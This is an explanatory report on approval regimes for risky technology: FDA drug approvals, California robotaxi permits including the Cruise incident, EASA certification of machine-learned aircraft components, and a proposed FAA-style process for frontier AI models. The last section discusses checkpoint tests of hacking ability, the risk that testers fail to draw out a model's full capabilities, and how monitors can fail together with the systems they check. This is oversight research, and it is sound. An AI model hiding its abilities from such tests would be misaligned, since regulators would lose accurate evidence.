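Some patients can't wait for a trial to show whether a drug prolongs life. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval based on a substitute measure, such as tumour shrinkage, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. Unlike a provisional type certificate for an aircraft, the approval doesn't expire on a fixed date, so it remains in force after a failed trial until someone withdraws it.

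In February 2011, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth early. In a trial of 463 women, 36% of those on the drug and 55% of those on a placebo gave birth before 37 weeks. The FDA accepted fewer early births as a likely sign of healthier babies.

The confirmatory trial enrolled 1,708 women, and its results came out in 2019. Of the women given the drug, 11.0% gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those given the placebo. Serious complications or death affected 5.6% of babies in the drug group and 5.0% in the placebo group, a difference that could easily be chance.

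The manufacturer argued that the second trial had enrolled mostly women outside the United States, who were at lower risk of early birth, and that Makena might still help women at higher risk. This was reasonable, but testing it required another trial. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020, the manufacturer contested it, and the FDA did not withdraw approval until April 2023. By then women had been taking Makena for 12 years, the last four after the confirmatory trial had failed.

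In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA a faster withdrawal procedure and let it require companies to have the confirmatory trial under way before approval. The second change may matter more, because patients are harder to recruit for a placebo group once their doctors can prescribe the drug.

### Approvals just before a deadline

Companies and patients had complained for years that the FDA reviewed drugs too slowly. Under a 1992 law, companies began paying fees for reviews, and the FDA promised to finish 90% of them on time. The deadline was six months for drugs that offered a major advance. For most others, it was 12 months at first and later ten. The FDA's income from fees depended partly on meeting these deadlines.

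Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, asked whether the deadlines led to worse decisions. They compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times, and counted how many later received a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest, or left the market for safety reasons. They initially reported such problems in 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others.

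The FDA said it could not replicate the figures. Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA official, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA's own records had missed others. His revised figures were 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Only 28% of the drugs in Carpenter's revised count were near a deadline, so he and Throckmorton evidently classified approvals differently.

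Classification matters because few drugs had problems. The revised percentages correspond to about 13 drugs with problems in the first group and 11 in the second. If four of the 13 belonged in the second group, the rates would be about 10% and 7%, too close to show much of a difference.

A later study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), supports the original finding. Among 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times higher for those approved near the deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times higher. Approvals also bunched at the deadline. Under the six-month target, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and the approval rate fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth.

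The deadlines may not be the cause, since reviewers take longer over difficult drugs, which may be riskier anyway. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. They also compared near-deadline drugs with drugs approved after a similar length of review before the deadlines existed, and got similar results. These checks weaken the objection but can't rule out unrecorded differences between the drugs. Carpenter and colleagues suspected that reviewers under time pressure cut short the final discussions about warnings and labels. If so, the FDA could keep its deadlines and reduce the harm by giving reviewers more time for those discussions.

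Abandoning review deadlines would have drawbacks too. Average drug review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, and patients can die waiting for a good drug. The FAA avoids deadline pressure by forbidding its staff to promise a certification date. But an applicant may then wait years without knowing when it will get an answer, as happened with the 777X.

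### Faster reviews and fewer trials

In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers that would cut some reviews to one or two months for companies whose drugs served national priorities, a much tighter deadline than in the reviews Carpenter studied. To compensate, the FDA planned to have reviewers work together as a team and companies submit parts of the application early, but it will take years of safety reports to show whether that works.

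The FDA has also reduced how much evidence it normally expects. In September 2025 it issued principles for very rare diseases under which one well-controlled trial, with supporting evidence, could be enough for approval. In February 2026 two of its leaders, Vinay Prasad and Marty Makary, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one such trial would become the default for new drugs in general, replacing the usual two. The law had allowed approval on this basis since 1997, and the FDA had often used it for cancer and rare diseases.

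A second trial mainly protects patients from drugs that passed the first by chance. By the usual statistical standard, a drug that does nothing has about a one in 40 chance of appearing to work in one trial, and a one in 1,600 chance in two independent trials. But if each trial has a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works, requiring two lowers that chance to 81%. Prasad and Makary argued that biological evidence can now take the place of the second trial. Their argument is more convincing when scientists understand how the drug works than when they have only a plausible explanation, since many drugs that fail in Phase 2 had one too.

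### California's three permits

California also lets exposure to automated vehicles grow in steps. The federal government doesn't have to approve an automated driving system before a company puts it on the road, so the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides. The DMV began permitting tests with a driver in the car in 2014. In April 2018 it began accepting applications to test without a driver and to offer the cars to the public, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018).

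The first permit requires a person in the driver's seat who watches the road and can take over immediately. The second allows tests with nobody in that seat. The third, for deployment, covers operation outside a test programme. Members of the public may ride in a test car, but the company can't charge them. A paid robotaxi service also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission.

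The California DMV rewrote these rules in April 2026. According to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must complete 50,000 test miles at each stage before moving to the next, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, which the state had previously excluded. A robotaxi therefore needs at least 100,000 test miles before driverless deployment, and a heavy truck needs at least a million.

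Companies must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires it to cover, among other things, the software's use of artificial intelligence, cybersecurity, the handling of test failures and the company's response to crashes. For driverless cars, it must also describe the operational design domain (the conditions in which the system is designed to work) and give the average and longest communication delays between the car and its remote staff.

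The DMV has considerable discretion over deployment permits. It grants one if the testing satisfies it that the vehicles pose no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define, as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out. The FAA, by contrast, would have to measure an aeroplane against a published climb gradient. A robotaxi company can't be sure in advance what will satisfy the DMV, but an official who sees an unexpected danger has more freedom to refuse a permit.

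A permit covers only the operation the company described. Covington, a law firm, counts seven kinds of change that need a modified permit, including changes to the level of automation or the days of operation. Each can require more test miles and a revised safety case. The DMV also gained the power to limit a fleet's size, location or speed, or the weather it may drive in, so it can reduce the public's exposure without ending a service.

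### The suspension of Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had permits for driverless testing and deployment in San Francisco. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission let it charge for rides across the city at any hour. A week later, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine, Cruise agreed to halve its fleet at the DMV's request.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it. Most human drivers would have known she was under the car, though they might also have failed to stop in time.

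Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the officials saw video of the collision but not of the dragging, which they learned about from another agency. Cruise said it had played the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that Cruise employees had tried to play it over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. On 24 October the DMV suspended both driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash with the federal road safety regulator.

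The suspension did not affect Cruise's permit for testing with a driver, so the company could keep collecting evidence with less risk to the public. Two days later, Cruise stopped all driverless operations nationwide. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

A mileage minimum would not have revealed the fault. Cruise had announced in February 2023 that its cars had driven one million miles without a driver, 20 times the distance California now requires at that stage. A structured analysis of what the car should do after hitting someone might have revealed it, and that is a good argument for the safety case. But the DMV, like the FAA with MCAS, relied on the company to describe its own system accurately.

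### What miles can prove about deaths

Under the 3/*p* rule for failure-free testing, 50,000 miles can prove little. Road crashes in the United States killed about 1.2 people per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024. A company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its automated cars have a lower death rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 11 years to cover that distance. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) gives a figure of 275 million miles, based on the slightly lower death rate of an earlier year.

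Driving 50,000 miles without a death is evidence only that a car's death rate is below one per 17,000 miles, a limit about 5,000 times the human average. California's minimum can therefore screen out cars that crash very often, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a car is less deadly than a human driver.

Injuries are common enough to measure sooner. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs the largest American robotaxi service. In a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared its crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. They also had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death, but this estimate is based on about two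 crashes, compared with 13 expected for human drivers, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 39% to 99%.

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the streets where they operate. The researchers worked for Waymo, but outsiders can check much of the crash data because companies must report serious crashes to the federal government. The human figures are less certain because drivers don't report every crash to the police, so the researchers had to estimate the number of unreported crashes. The results cover almost no driving on motorways or in snow, and they combine several versions of the software.

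Waymo's 56.7 million miles are too few to establish whether its death rate is below the national average. Even with no deaths, that distance would support only a rate below about 5.3 deaths per 100 million miles, more than four times the national average. One person did die, in January 2025, when a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo. The Waymo could hardly have prevented that crash, but with so few deaths, choosing whether to count one can greatly change the result.

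A good average can also hide a specific fault. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times. Nobody was hurt, so these incidents would not appear in a count of injuries. Waymo issued a software recall that December.

### Approval under UN and British rules

Many countries outside the United States approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. Under a 1958 United Nations agreement, approval by one member country counts in the others that apply the same regulation. The first UN regulation to let a car drive itself, adopted in 2020, covers only lane keeping on motorways and similar roads. In January 2026 a UN working group agreed on a draft regulation for automated driving in general and sent it for a vote in June. If adopted then, it would normally take effect early in 2027.

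Britain passed its own law, the Automated Vehicles Act, in 2024. It requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes drivers who are drunk or asleep. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. In 2025 it said it would let companies run pilot taxi and bus services earlier, from spring 2026, under separate permits.

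| Scheme | What the authority approves | Main evidence | Control after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | A company's operation of its vehicles in stated conditions | Test miles at each stage and a safety case | The DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit |
| UN draft | A type of vehicle with its driving system | A safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and track and road tests | The manufacturer monitors and reports, and the authority can withdraw approval |
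| Britain | A vehicle's self-driving features, with a named company responsible for them | Evidence that it meets the "careful and competent" standard | The government can fine the company or change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation |

Only California requires every company to go through the same stages. The UN draft requires a manufacturer to test on real roads, but it doesn't set a required number of miles or make the manufacturer start with a small fleet. This suits a carmaker that sells the same model in 40 countries. But a fault the tests missed could reach many thousands of cars at once, so the regulation depends more on the manufacturer reporting problems quickly. Britain's pilot permits allow a company to start small, with the local licensing authority's consent also needed for a taxi-like service. However, a company may apply for full authorisation without having run a pilot.

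The British law deals most directly with what went wrong between Cruise and the DMV. A company commits a crime if it gives false safety information or withholds required information, and its senior managers can be prosecuted too.

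## Certifying machine-learned components in aircraft

DO-178C relies on tracing each requirement to code, which does not work for a neural network because the network's behaviour comes mostly from data. Engineers write a fairly short program that multiplies and adds numbers, and an automatic procedure then adjusts its parameters, often millions of them, until the outputs match a set of examples. A requirement to detect a drone in a camera image cannot be traced to any single line of code or parameter.

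Code coverage has little value here either, because a network that had learned nothing would score as well as a good one. The program does almost the same arithmetic for every image, so one photograph can exercise nearly all of the code. Even the strict coverage criterion for Level A is easy to meet because the program makes few decisions.

The requirements are also incomplete in a way that is new to aviation. Nobody can write an exact rule for how a drone looks in a 640 by 640 pixel image, which contains about 1.2 million colour values, so the training examples have to supply what the written requirements leave out. A wrong label on a training image is therefore rather like a mistake in a requirement. In a paper for an Asia-Pacific conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) states that the behaviour of a machine-learned model cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind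 it.

### The W-shaped process

In March 2024, EASA published a concept paper on how applicants might certify machine-learned components. Its approach, called learning assurance, extends development assurance to the learning process and adds evidence that the network will perform well enough on new data.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design down the left side and verification up the right. EASA adds a second V to make a W. The developer trains a network and verifies it, then converts it for the aircraft's computer and verifies it again. The W applies to what EASA calls the AI constituent, which is the network plus the ordinary software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. The rest of the system follows the usual V.

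The applicant first writes a plan that proposes a means of compliance for every learning-assurance objective. An auditor can review this plan before training starts, as in the planning audit for ordinary software.

The applicant defines the network's operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which it has to work. In *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions*, Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues (2024) did this for a ground-based camera system that detects intruding drones, following EASA's guidance and a draft aviation standard. Their domain included drones between half a metre and a metre in size, in town or country, from 6 am to 10 pm, in sunny or slightly cloudy weather. They translated these conditions into limits on image properties, such as average brightness.

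They kept some awkward cases in the domain, such as a green drone against grass. They treated others as outliers, such as a distant aeroplane that looks like a drone, which the operator can make rare by not installing the system near an airport. An auditor would examine the range set for each condition and the experts' review of whether any condition is missing. The auditor should also check that every exclusion has become an operating limitation, because otherwise the system will still encounter the excluded cases.

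Before collecting data, the applicant specifies requirements for its accuracy and resolution, how to label it, how to trace it to its source, and how independent the training and test data must be. The auditor compares these requirements with the domain. For example, if the system has to work at night, the requirements should include pictures taken in the dark.

Belcaid and colleagues found that 70% of the objects in their original images were in a narrow area at the centre. A real intruder would often enter from the side, where a network trained on those images might do badly. The researchers cropped and rearranged the images to spread the objects evenly, and also changed backgrounds and brightness. The final data set was more than three times the size of the original.

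An auditor would want to see the distributions before and after, the labelling records, and a trail from each altered image to its source. The trail matters because moving a drone around a picture does not add a new kind of drone. Belcaid and colleagues divided the images into training, validation and test sets at the end of this process. Unless they took further precautions, pieces of one photograph could have appeared in both the training and test sets, making the test too easy.

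Checking whether the data cover the whole domain is harder. One method EASA describes is to divide the domain into boxes and count the examples in each. Five conditions with ten bands each give 100,000 boxes. Ten conditions give 10 billion, and most will be empty. EASA acknowledges that the assessment usually takes extensive expert judgement.

**Training.** The developer trains the network on one set of data and compares versions on another, the validation set, repeating this as often as necessary. The auditor examines the reasons for choosing that type of network, the settings, the record of errors during training, and evidence that repeating the process produces a similar result. If the developer later shrinks the network to save memory, the auditor also needs to see how this changed its behaviour.

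**Verification of the trained network.** The developer now uses the test set, which should share no data points with the training and validation sets. The evidence includes the measured error rate and a list showing which tests cover which requirements. It also includes results for noisy inputs, bad conditions such as fog, images from outside the domain, and images designed to fool the network. If the network fails and the developer uses the test results to correct it, the test set may no longer be independent, and the developer may have to collect a new one.

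**Implementation on the target hardware.** Engineers freeze the network and convert it to a format that the aircraft's computer can run, often storing each parameter with fewer digits. A small rounding difference can turn a narrow "yes" into a "no". The auditor checks the list of conversions, the allowed difference in output, and the requirements for memory and worst-case running time.

**Verification on the target hardware.** The developer reuses the test set to test the converted network against its requirements, and compares its outputs with those of the original network. An auditor would look at these results and at timings measured on the target hardware. An independent check then confirms that the developer managed the data and training properly throughout. Finally, the machine-learned component joins the rest of the system for ordinary verification.

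### Estimating errors on unseen data

EASA asks for a numerical limit on how much worse the network might perform in service than in development. Statistical learning theory offers one. Let *N* be the number of training examples, *d* a measure of the complexity of that family of networks, and *δ* the accepted chance of being wrong. The gap between the two error rates is then less than

√{[*d* ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)] / *N*}.

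Suppose *d* is one million and the developer has a million training images. With *δ* at 5%, the formula gives a gap of 0.83, so a network that made no mistakes in training could still be wrong up to 83% of the time. Reducing the gap to one percentage point would take about 124 billion images.

EASA accepts that such limits are often too loose for large networks, and suggests deriving one from a large test set instead. If a network gets 2% of 20,000 independent test images wrong, a standard inequality puts its true error rate below 2.9% with 95% confidence. This limit is far more useful, but it applies only to images drawn from the same conditions as the test. The images must also be independent, because 20,000 frames from 40 drone flights may provide little more information than 40 separate pictures.

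### EASA's levels of AI

EASA classifies applications into levels by how much authority the system has. These levels are separate from the development assurance level (DAL), which depends on how much harm a failure could do. The same runway-finding network could be Level 1 if it highlights the runway on a display, Level 2 if it steers while the pilot supervises, and Level 3 if it lands the aircraft by itself.

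| AI level | Division of work | EASA's coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system gathers or analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | Outside the 2024 guidance |
| 1A and 1B | The system adds to what the user perceives (1A) or helps the user choose an action (1B), and the user carries out every action | 2024 guidance and 2025 proposal |
| 2A and 2B | The system can choose and carry out actions, cooperating (2A) or collaborating (2B) with a user who can override it | 2024 guidance and 2025 proposal |
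| 3A and 3B | The system has full authority, with a person safeguarding it remotely (3A) or nobody supervising (3B) | Draft guidance of June 2026 |

The 2024 paper also sets limits by DAL. For networks trained on labelled examples, EASA will at first accept nothing above Level C, which excludes any network whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. For those trained on unlabelled examples, the limit is Level D, because the methods for checking the result are less mature. EASA says it will not accept a network that keeps learning in service. It intends to revisit at least some of these limits as it gains experience.

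### The rules in late 2026

None of this is yet binding law. In November 2025 EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal covers AI Levels 1 and 2 and opened for three months of public comment. The specifications are generic. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to carry them into the regulations for each area of aviation. When EASA described its recent work for the September 2026 conference, it listed the 2025 proposal but not a second one. Until the second step is complete, aircraft manufacturers will not know exactly how the certification rules will apply the specifications.

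The third version of the concept paper came out as a draft on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) says this version adds Level 3 and two more kinds of AI: reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge. In the meantime, EASA can apply its guidance to a particular project through a certification review item, the European counterpart of the FAA's issue paper.

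SAE International and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, are also jointly writing a standard that could become the machine-learning counterpart to DO-178C, which covers conventional software. It was numbered ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. In 2024 Belcaid and colleagues expected the first public version in the second quarter of 2025. In August 2026 Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, still called it forthcoming, now as AS6983. Without a published standard, an applicant has to negotiate much of its means of compliance with the authority, which takes longer and may produce different answers in different projects.

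The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) separates "learned" AI, whose parameters stay fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Test results for a learned network continue to apply until somebody installs a new version. If each aircraft kept learning, two aeroplanes of the same type would soon behave differently, and neither would match the design the FAA had tested. The agency proposes to start with lower-risk uses of learned AI and gain experience before going further. The roadmap is a plan of work and does not give applicants a method that the FAA has agreed to accept.

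Dubois wrote in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the first products might be systems that warn pilots of a likely runway overrun, followed by systems that detect other traffic. In September 2026, EASA still described aircrew assistance as something developers were exploring.

### Runway signs and collision avoidance

Researchers have tried parts of the process on real problems. In *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), Dmitriev and colleagues designed a system that detects and reads airport signs, and argued that it could meet the requirements for Level C. They had earlier argued for Level D with one network. For Level C they used two networks of different designs and managed the data more strictly. The work is a research demonstration, and no authority has approved the system on the basis of it.

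The 2026 German Aerospace Center study by Christensen and colleagues addresses a more dangerous function, collision avoidance. A new family of systems, ACAS X, looks up its advice in tables calculated in advance. The tables need at least 4 gigabytes of memory, while a current flight management computer may have half a gigabyte. A neural network can reproduce a table in much less space, but it gets some entries wrong, and a wrong entry could make the system advise a pilot to turn towards the other aircraft.

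A safety net is a small lookup table that stores the right answer wherever the network is wrong. Christensen and colleagues trained networks on two simplified, public versions of the system, then checked every entry to find the errors and build the table. In use, the software searches the table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

| | Horizontal advice | Vertical advice |
|---|---|---|
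| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Entries checked | About 2.15 million | About 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Errors to store (calculated) | About 7,500 | About 814,000 |
| Memory for networks and lookup table | About 5 megabytes | About 234 megabytes |

The combination agrees with the original table at every entry. Unseen data is not a problem because the table already contains every correct answer, and the network only has to memorise them. The researchers therefore used the same data for training and testing, which would be a serious mistake in most machine learning. The method could not protect a camera-based system, because nobody can list the right answer for every possible picture.

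The guarantee has two further limits. Real aircraft fly between the table's grid points, so the software uses the nearest one, and the guarantee does not cover whether that point's advice is best for the aircraft's exact position. An earlier version by other researchers verified agreement over continuous regions, but only for fixed speeds and one value of the time to closest approach. The second limit is that the safety net will reproduce any bad advice in the original table.

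The reduction in memory is also less impressive than it looks, because Christensen and colleagues compare their simplified systems with the 4 gigabytes needed for the real one. They warn that a full-scale version would be considerably larger than theirs. Their software uses only the best advice at each grid point, so a plain table could store one byte per point. That table would take about 2 megabytes for horizontal advice and 36 for vertical, less than the safety nets do. The study shows how to make a network's output exact, but it does not yet give a reason to prefer a network to a table. A wrong advisory could be catastrophic, so the function would also require a higher DAL than EASA currently accepts for machine learning.

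### Monitors and backups

Most networks will make some errors that nobody has listed, so the rest of the system has to limit the damage. A hypothetical network might find the runway in a camera image and guide the aircraft to land. Wrong guidance near the ground could be catastrophic, which would put an unprotected network at Level A. As a safeguard, a conventional program could compare the guidance with satellite position and height above the ground, and command the aircraft to climb away if they disagree.

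The developer could then divide the levels as in the pitch-trim example, with the monitor at Level A and the network at Level C, the highest level EASA allows for a network. The monitor can be much simpler than the network because it only has to detect an implausible answer, not find the runway.

EASA does not allow this kind of reduction within the AI constituent, so the monitor would presumably have to be outside it. A developer could not put two different networks in one constituent, as in the runway-sign system, and claim a lower level for each on the grounds that they check each other. This caution is reasonable because two networks trained on the same pictures may both fail on a sign half covered by snow, however different their designs.

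A conventional monitor can also share a weakness with the network. Suppose the network is wrong on one approach in 1,000, and the monitor relies on the same camera. Engineers insert wrong answers on randomly chosen approaches and find that the monitor misses one in 200 of them. If the two failed independently, an undetected wrong answer would occur on one approach in 200,000, but the shared camera could make them fail together more often than that.

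But suppose that low sun occurs on 1% of approaches and causes half of the network's errors, and that the monitor catches every error except in low sun, when it misses half. Both earlier figures still hold. A quarter of the network's errors now get through, affecting one approach in 4,000, which is 50 times the earlier estimate. A monitor based on satellite positioning would avoid this problem because it does not depend on light. It would still fail along with the network if both relied on the same wrong runway coordinates.

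EASA also asks applicants to have the system monitor whether it is inside its operational design domain and detect unfamiliar inputs. These checks can catch only conditions that somebody defined or that the detector can recognise. If the engineers forgot about wet runways, that condition may be missing from both the training data and the monitor.

The pilot is another backup, especially at AI Levels 1 and 2. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and it asks applicants to assess whether users will lose skills by relying on the system. Pilots may also react more slowly than the developer assumes, as happened with MCAS. A pilot who has watched the network land safely 500 times may be slower to notice a bad approach than one who took part in the simulator tests.

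### Iterative development and fixed gates

Machine learning developers repeatedly change the data and retrain, which Christensen and colleagues say fits poorly with aviation standards built around documents and phases. They cite a survey that calls this mismatch a central obstacle to using AI in aircraft. Several researchers, including members of the same team, want to combine EASA's W with DevOps, in which development, release and feedback from operation form a continuous cycle.

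Repeated training does not by itself rule out stage gates, since a developer can train a thousand versions of a model before reaching a gate. Conventional engineers also revise their designs many times. EASA includes loops in its diagram of the W-shaped process and discusses automated tools for handling data and building models. If these tools record each version's data, settings and results, they may produce the documents an auditor needs as a by-product.

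The conflict is more serious when training changes the requirements. Suppose the runway-finding network performs badly in fog. EASA allows the developer to set a narrower domain for the network than for the whole system, so the developer could exclude fog and report a much lower error rate. This is legitimate if the aircraft stops using the network in fog and the developer repeats the tests on new data. It would be wrong to drop 30 difficult images because they spoil the result and then describe the rest as the intended domain. The authority needs to see the domain before and after the change, and the reason for it, because it could not tell from the final version alone which of these happened.

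Final testing also limits how often a developer can repeat the development loop, because each failed attempt may use up a test set and real flight data are expensive. A team that expects to need five attempts could set aside five test sets at the start. This would keep the tests valid, but each set would be smaller, so the limit on the error rate would be looser. If the 20,000 images above were divided into five sets of 4,000, a measured error rate of 2% would support only the claim that the true rate is below about 3.9%.

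The existing gates can probably be adapted for a fixed network at Level C or below, because the developer can finish iterating before asking for approval. At Levels A and B, the main obstacle is the lack of convincing evidence, which a more flexible process would not provide. Christensen and colleagues cite a systematic review that found no single method sufficient at every level of criticality. Formal proof, monitoring during operation and design restrictions each cover only some of the objectives.

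The case for a different process is stronger after the aircraft enters service. If an airline's cameras record a new kind of runway light that confuses the network, and a correction takes two years to approve, passengers are exposed to the fault for those two years. Aviation authorities could borrow the FDA's predetermined change control plans and approve a narrow kind of retraining in advance, but they would need staff who could tell whether the new runway light was inside the approved domain.

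## A proposed certification process for frontier AI

EASA's guidance assumes that a developer can state a network's purpose, such as finding a runway, and the conditions in which it must work. Frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest current level of capability, has no such narrow purpose. The same model may write software for a bank and answer a teenager's questions about medicine.

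Some researchers have proposed certifying AI in stages. *Certifiable Artificial Intelligence Through Data Fusion* (Blasch, Bin and Liu, 2021) outlines a process with four phases, from idea to deployment, and a decision in each to continue, stop or try again. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) describes a much more detailed process for frontier models. It takes most of its structure from FAA type certification, and no government has adopted it.

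Salvador thinks the FAA's process suits frontier AI because AI developers already follow steps similar to those of aircraft makers. They design a model, spend months and a great deal of money producing it, then test and release it. Few companies can afford to build the largest models, so a regulator would have few applicants. He also cites the FAA's record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. That figure excludes the two 737 MAX crashes because the airlines were foreign.

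### Five phases and a gate before training

In Salvador's process, an imaginary agency called the Federal AI Administration (FAIA) decides whether a project may pass each gate. A board of FAIA officials and independent experts handles the larger projects.

| Phase | Main work | What the gate requires | What the gate opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | The developer plans the model and consults the FAIA informally | A report of the computing it plans to use | The rest of the process, for models above 10²⁶ operations |
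| Before training | The developer applies to train, and the FAIA checks the application | A training authorisation | Training |
| Training | The FAIA monitors the training, and both sides agree on requirements and tests | The certification basis, the certification plan and the final model | Testing for approval |
| Compliance showing and finding | The developer tests the model, and the FAIA checks the results | A model deployment card and instructions for continued safety | Release on the card's terms |
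| Post-deployment | Further tests, incident reports and inspections | No further gate | Continued use, unless the FAIA suspends or revokes the certificate |

The first gate filters out most projects, mainly by the number of arithmetic operations needed to train the model. Models that take more operations to train tend to be more capable. Developers can estimate the number in advance, so the FAIA can decide which projects to examine before training begins. It can also examine a smaller model if the design is unusual.

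The application for a training authorisation has five parts:

- The model details cover the design, the training data and the planned deployment, such as a public website.
- The training timeline gives the number of operations and the order of the training stages.
- The capability estimates forecast how well the model will perform at several checkpoints. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the unfinished model that engineers can test.
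- The safety measures include regular tests during training, and protections strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the forecast.
- The security section covers the data centres, and every other place or account from which someone could reach the model.

Salvador wants a gate before training because a finished model is essentially a file of numbers. A thief can copy it without paying for the training, and nobody can reliably recover the copy. The gate therefore serves much the same purpose as the NRC's check before an operator loads fuel. The FAA's nearest equivalent, the experimental certificate, requires much less.

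### A checkpoint outside the forecast

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. One test consists of 200 tasks that involve breaking into computers on an isolated network. The FAIA accepts the developer's forecasts and authorises the training.

| Share of training completed | Forecast success rate | Accepted range | Measured or revised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 6–14% | 12% measured |
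| 50% | 20% | 14–26% | 38% measured |
| 75% | 28% | 21–35% | 50% in the revised forecast |
| 100% | 35% | 27–43% | 60% in the revised forecast |

Halfway through, the model completes 76 tasks, or 38%, which is already more than the developer expected of the finished model. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 45%, well above the accepted range.

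The developer now has to revise its remaining forecasts. It doesn't have to explain the surprise, because possibly nobody can. Salvador gives the FAIA three main options:

- It can let training continue if the developer shows that the new ability is no great concern, or if later results match the revised forecasts.
- It can require stronger safety measures and better security for the training run and the data centre.
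- It can pause training in an extreme case, or if it would probably have refused the authorisation had it known the new forecasts.

In this example, a model that succeeds at 60% of the break-ins would be more attractive to thieves, so the FAIA would probably demand better security. If the security improvements take three months and the next checkpoint is a month away, the developer has a good reason to pause.

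A result below the range also calls for a new forecast. The model may be weaker than expected, or the testers may have failed to draw out its full abilities. Salvador therefore wants testers to use the best available methods to do so, including extra training on the task.

The forecasts are the least proven part of the process. Developers can predict a model's general accuracy from the computing and data they use, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. A developer could also avoid surprises by forecasting a range as wide as 10% to 70%. Salvador would accept wide ranges for novel models as long as the developer narrows them during training. To discourage developers from exaggerating their uncertainty, the FAIA would have to base security requirements on the top of the range.

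### From testing to release

The developer and the FAIA write the certification basis while the model trains. This saves time and lets them add special conditions for abilities that appear at the checkpoints. But it weakens the protection the FAA gets from setting the criterion before the result is known. A developer that already knows its model helps with 4 in 1,000 prohibited requests has a reason to argue for a limit of 5 in 1,000. The FAIA could reduce this problem by putting standard limits into regulations before anyone applies, which Salvador also recommends.

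Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000. Under the 3/*p* rule, 3,000 independent requests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below the limit. If the model helps with 12 of them, it fails. The developer can retrain the model, but then has to repeat a large sample of the earlier tests in case other behaviour has changed. The developer can also ask to release the model only to approved security firms, for which the FAIA might set a different limit.

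The FAIA gets full access to the model, so it can repeat some of the developer's tests and add its own. Salvador suggests keeping the choice of repeated tests secret from the developer. If the FAIA is satisfied, it issues the deployment card, which lists the permitted uses and makes all others illegal. After release, the developer must test the model periodically with the latest tools and report incidents, including near misses. The developer can keep the model in service while correcting a weakness through further training, as long as it tells the FAIA.

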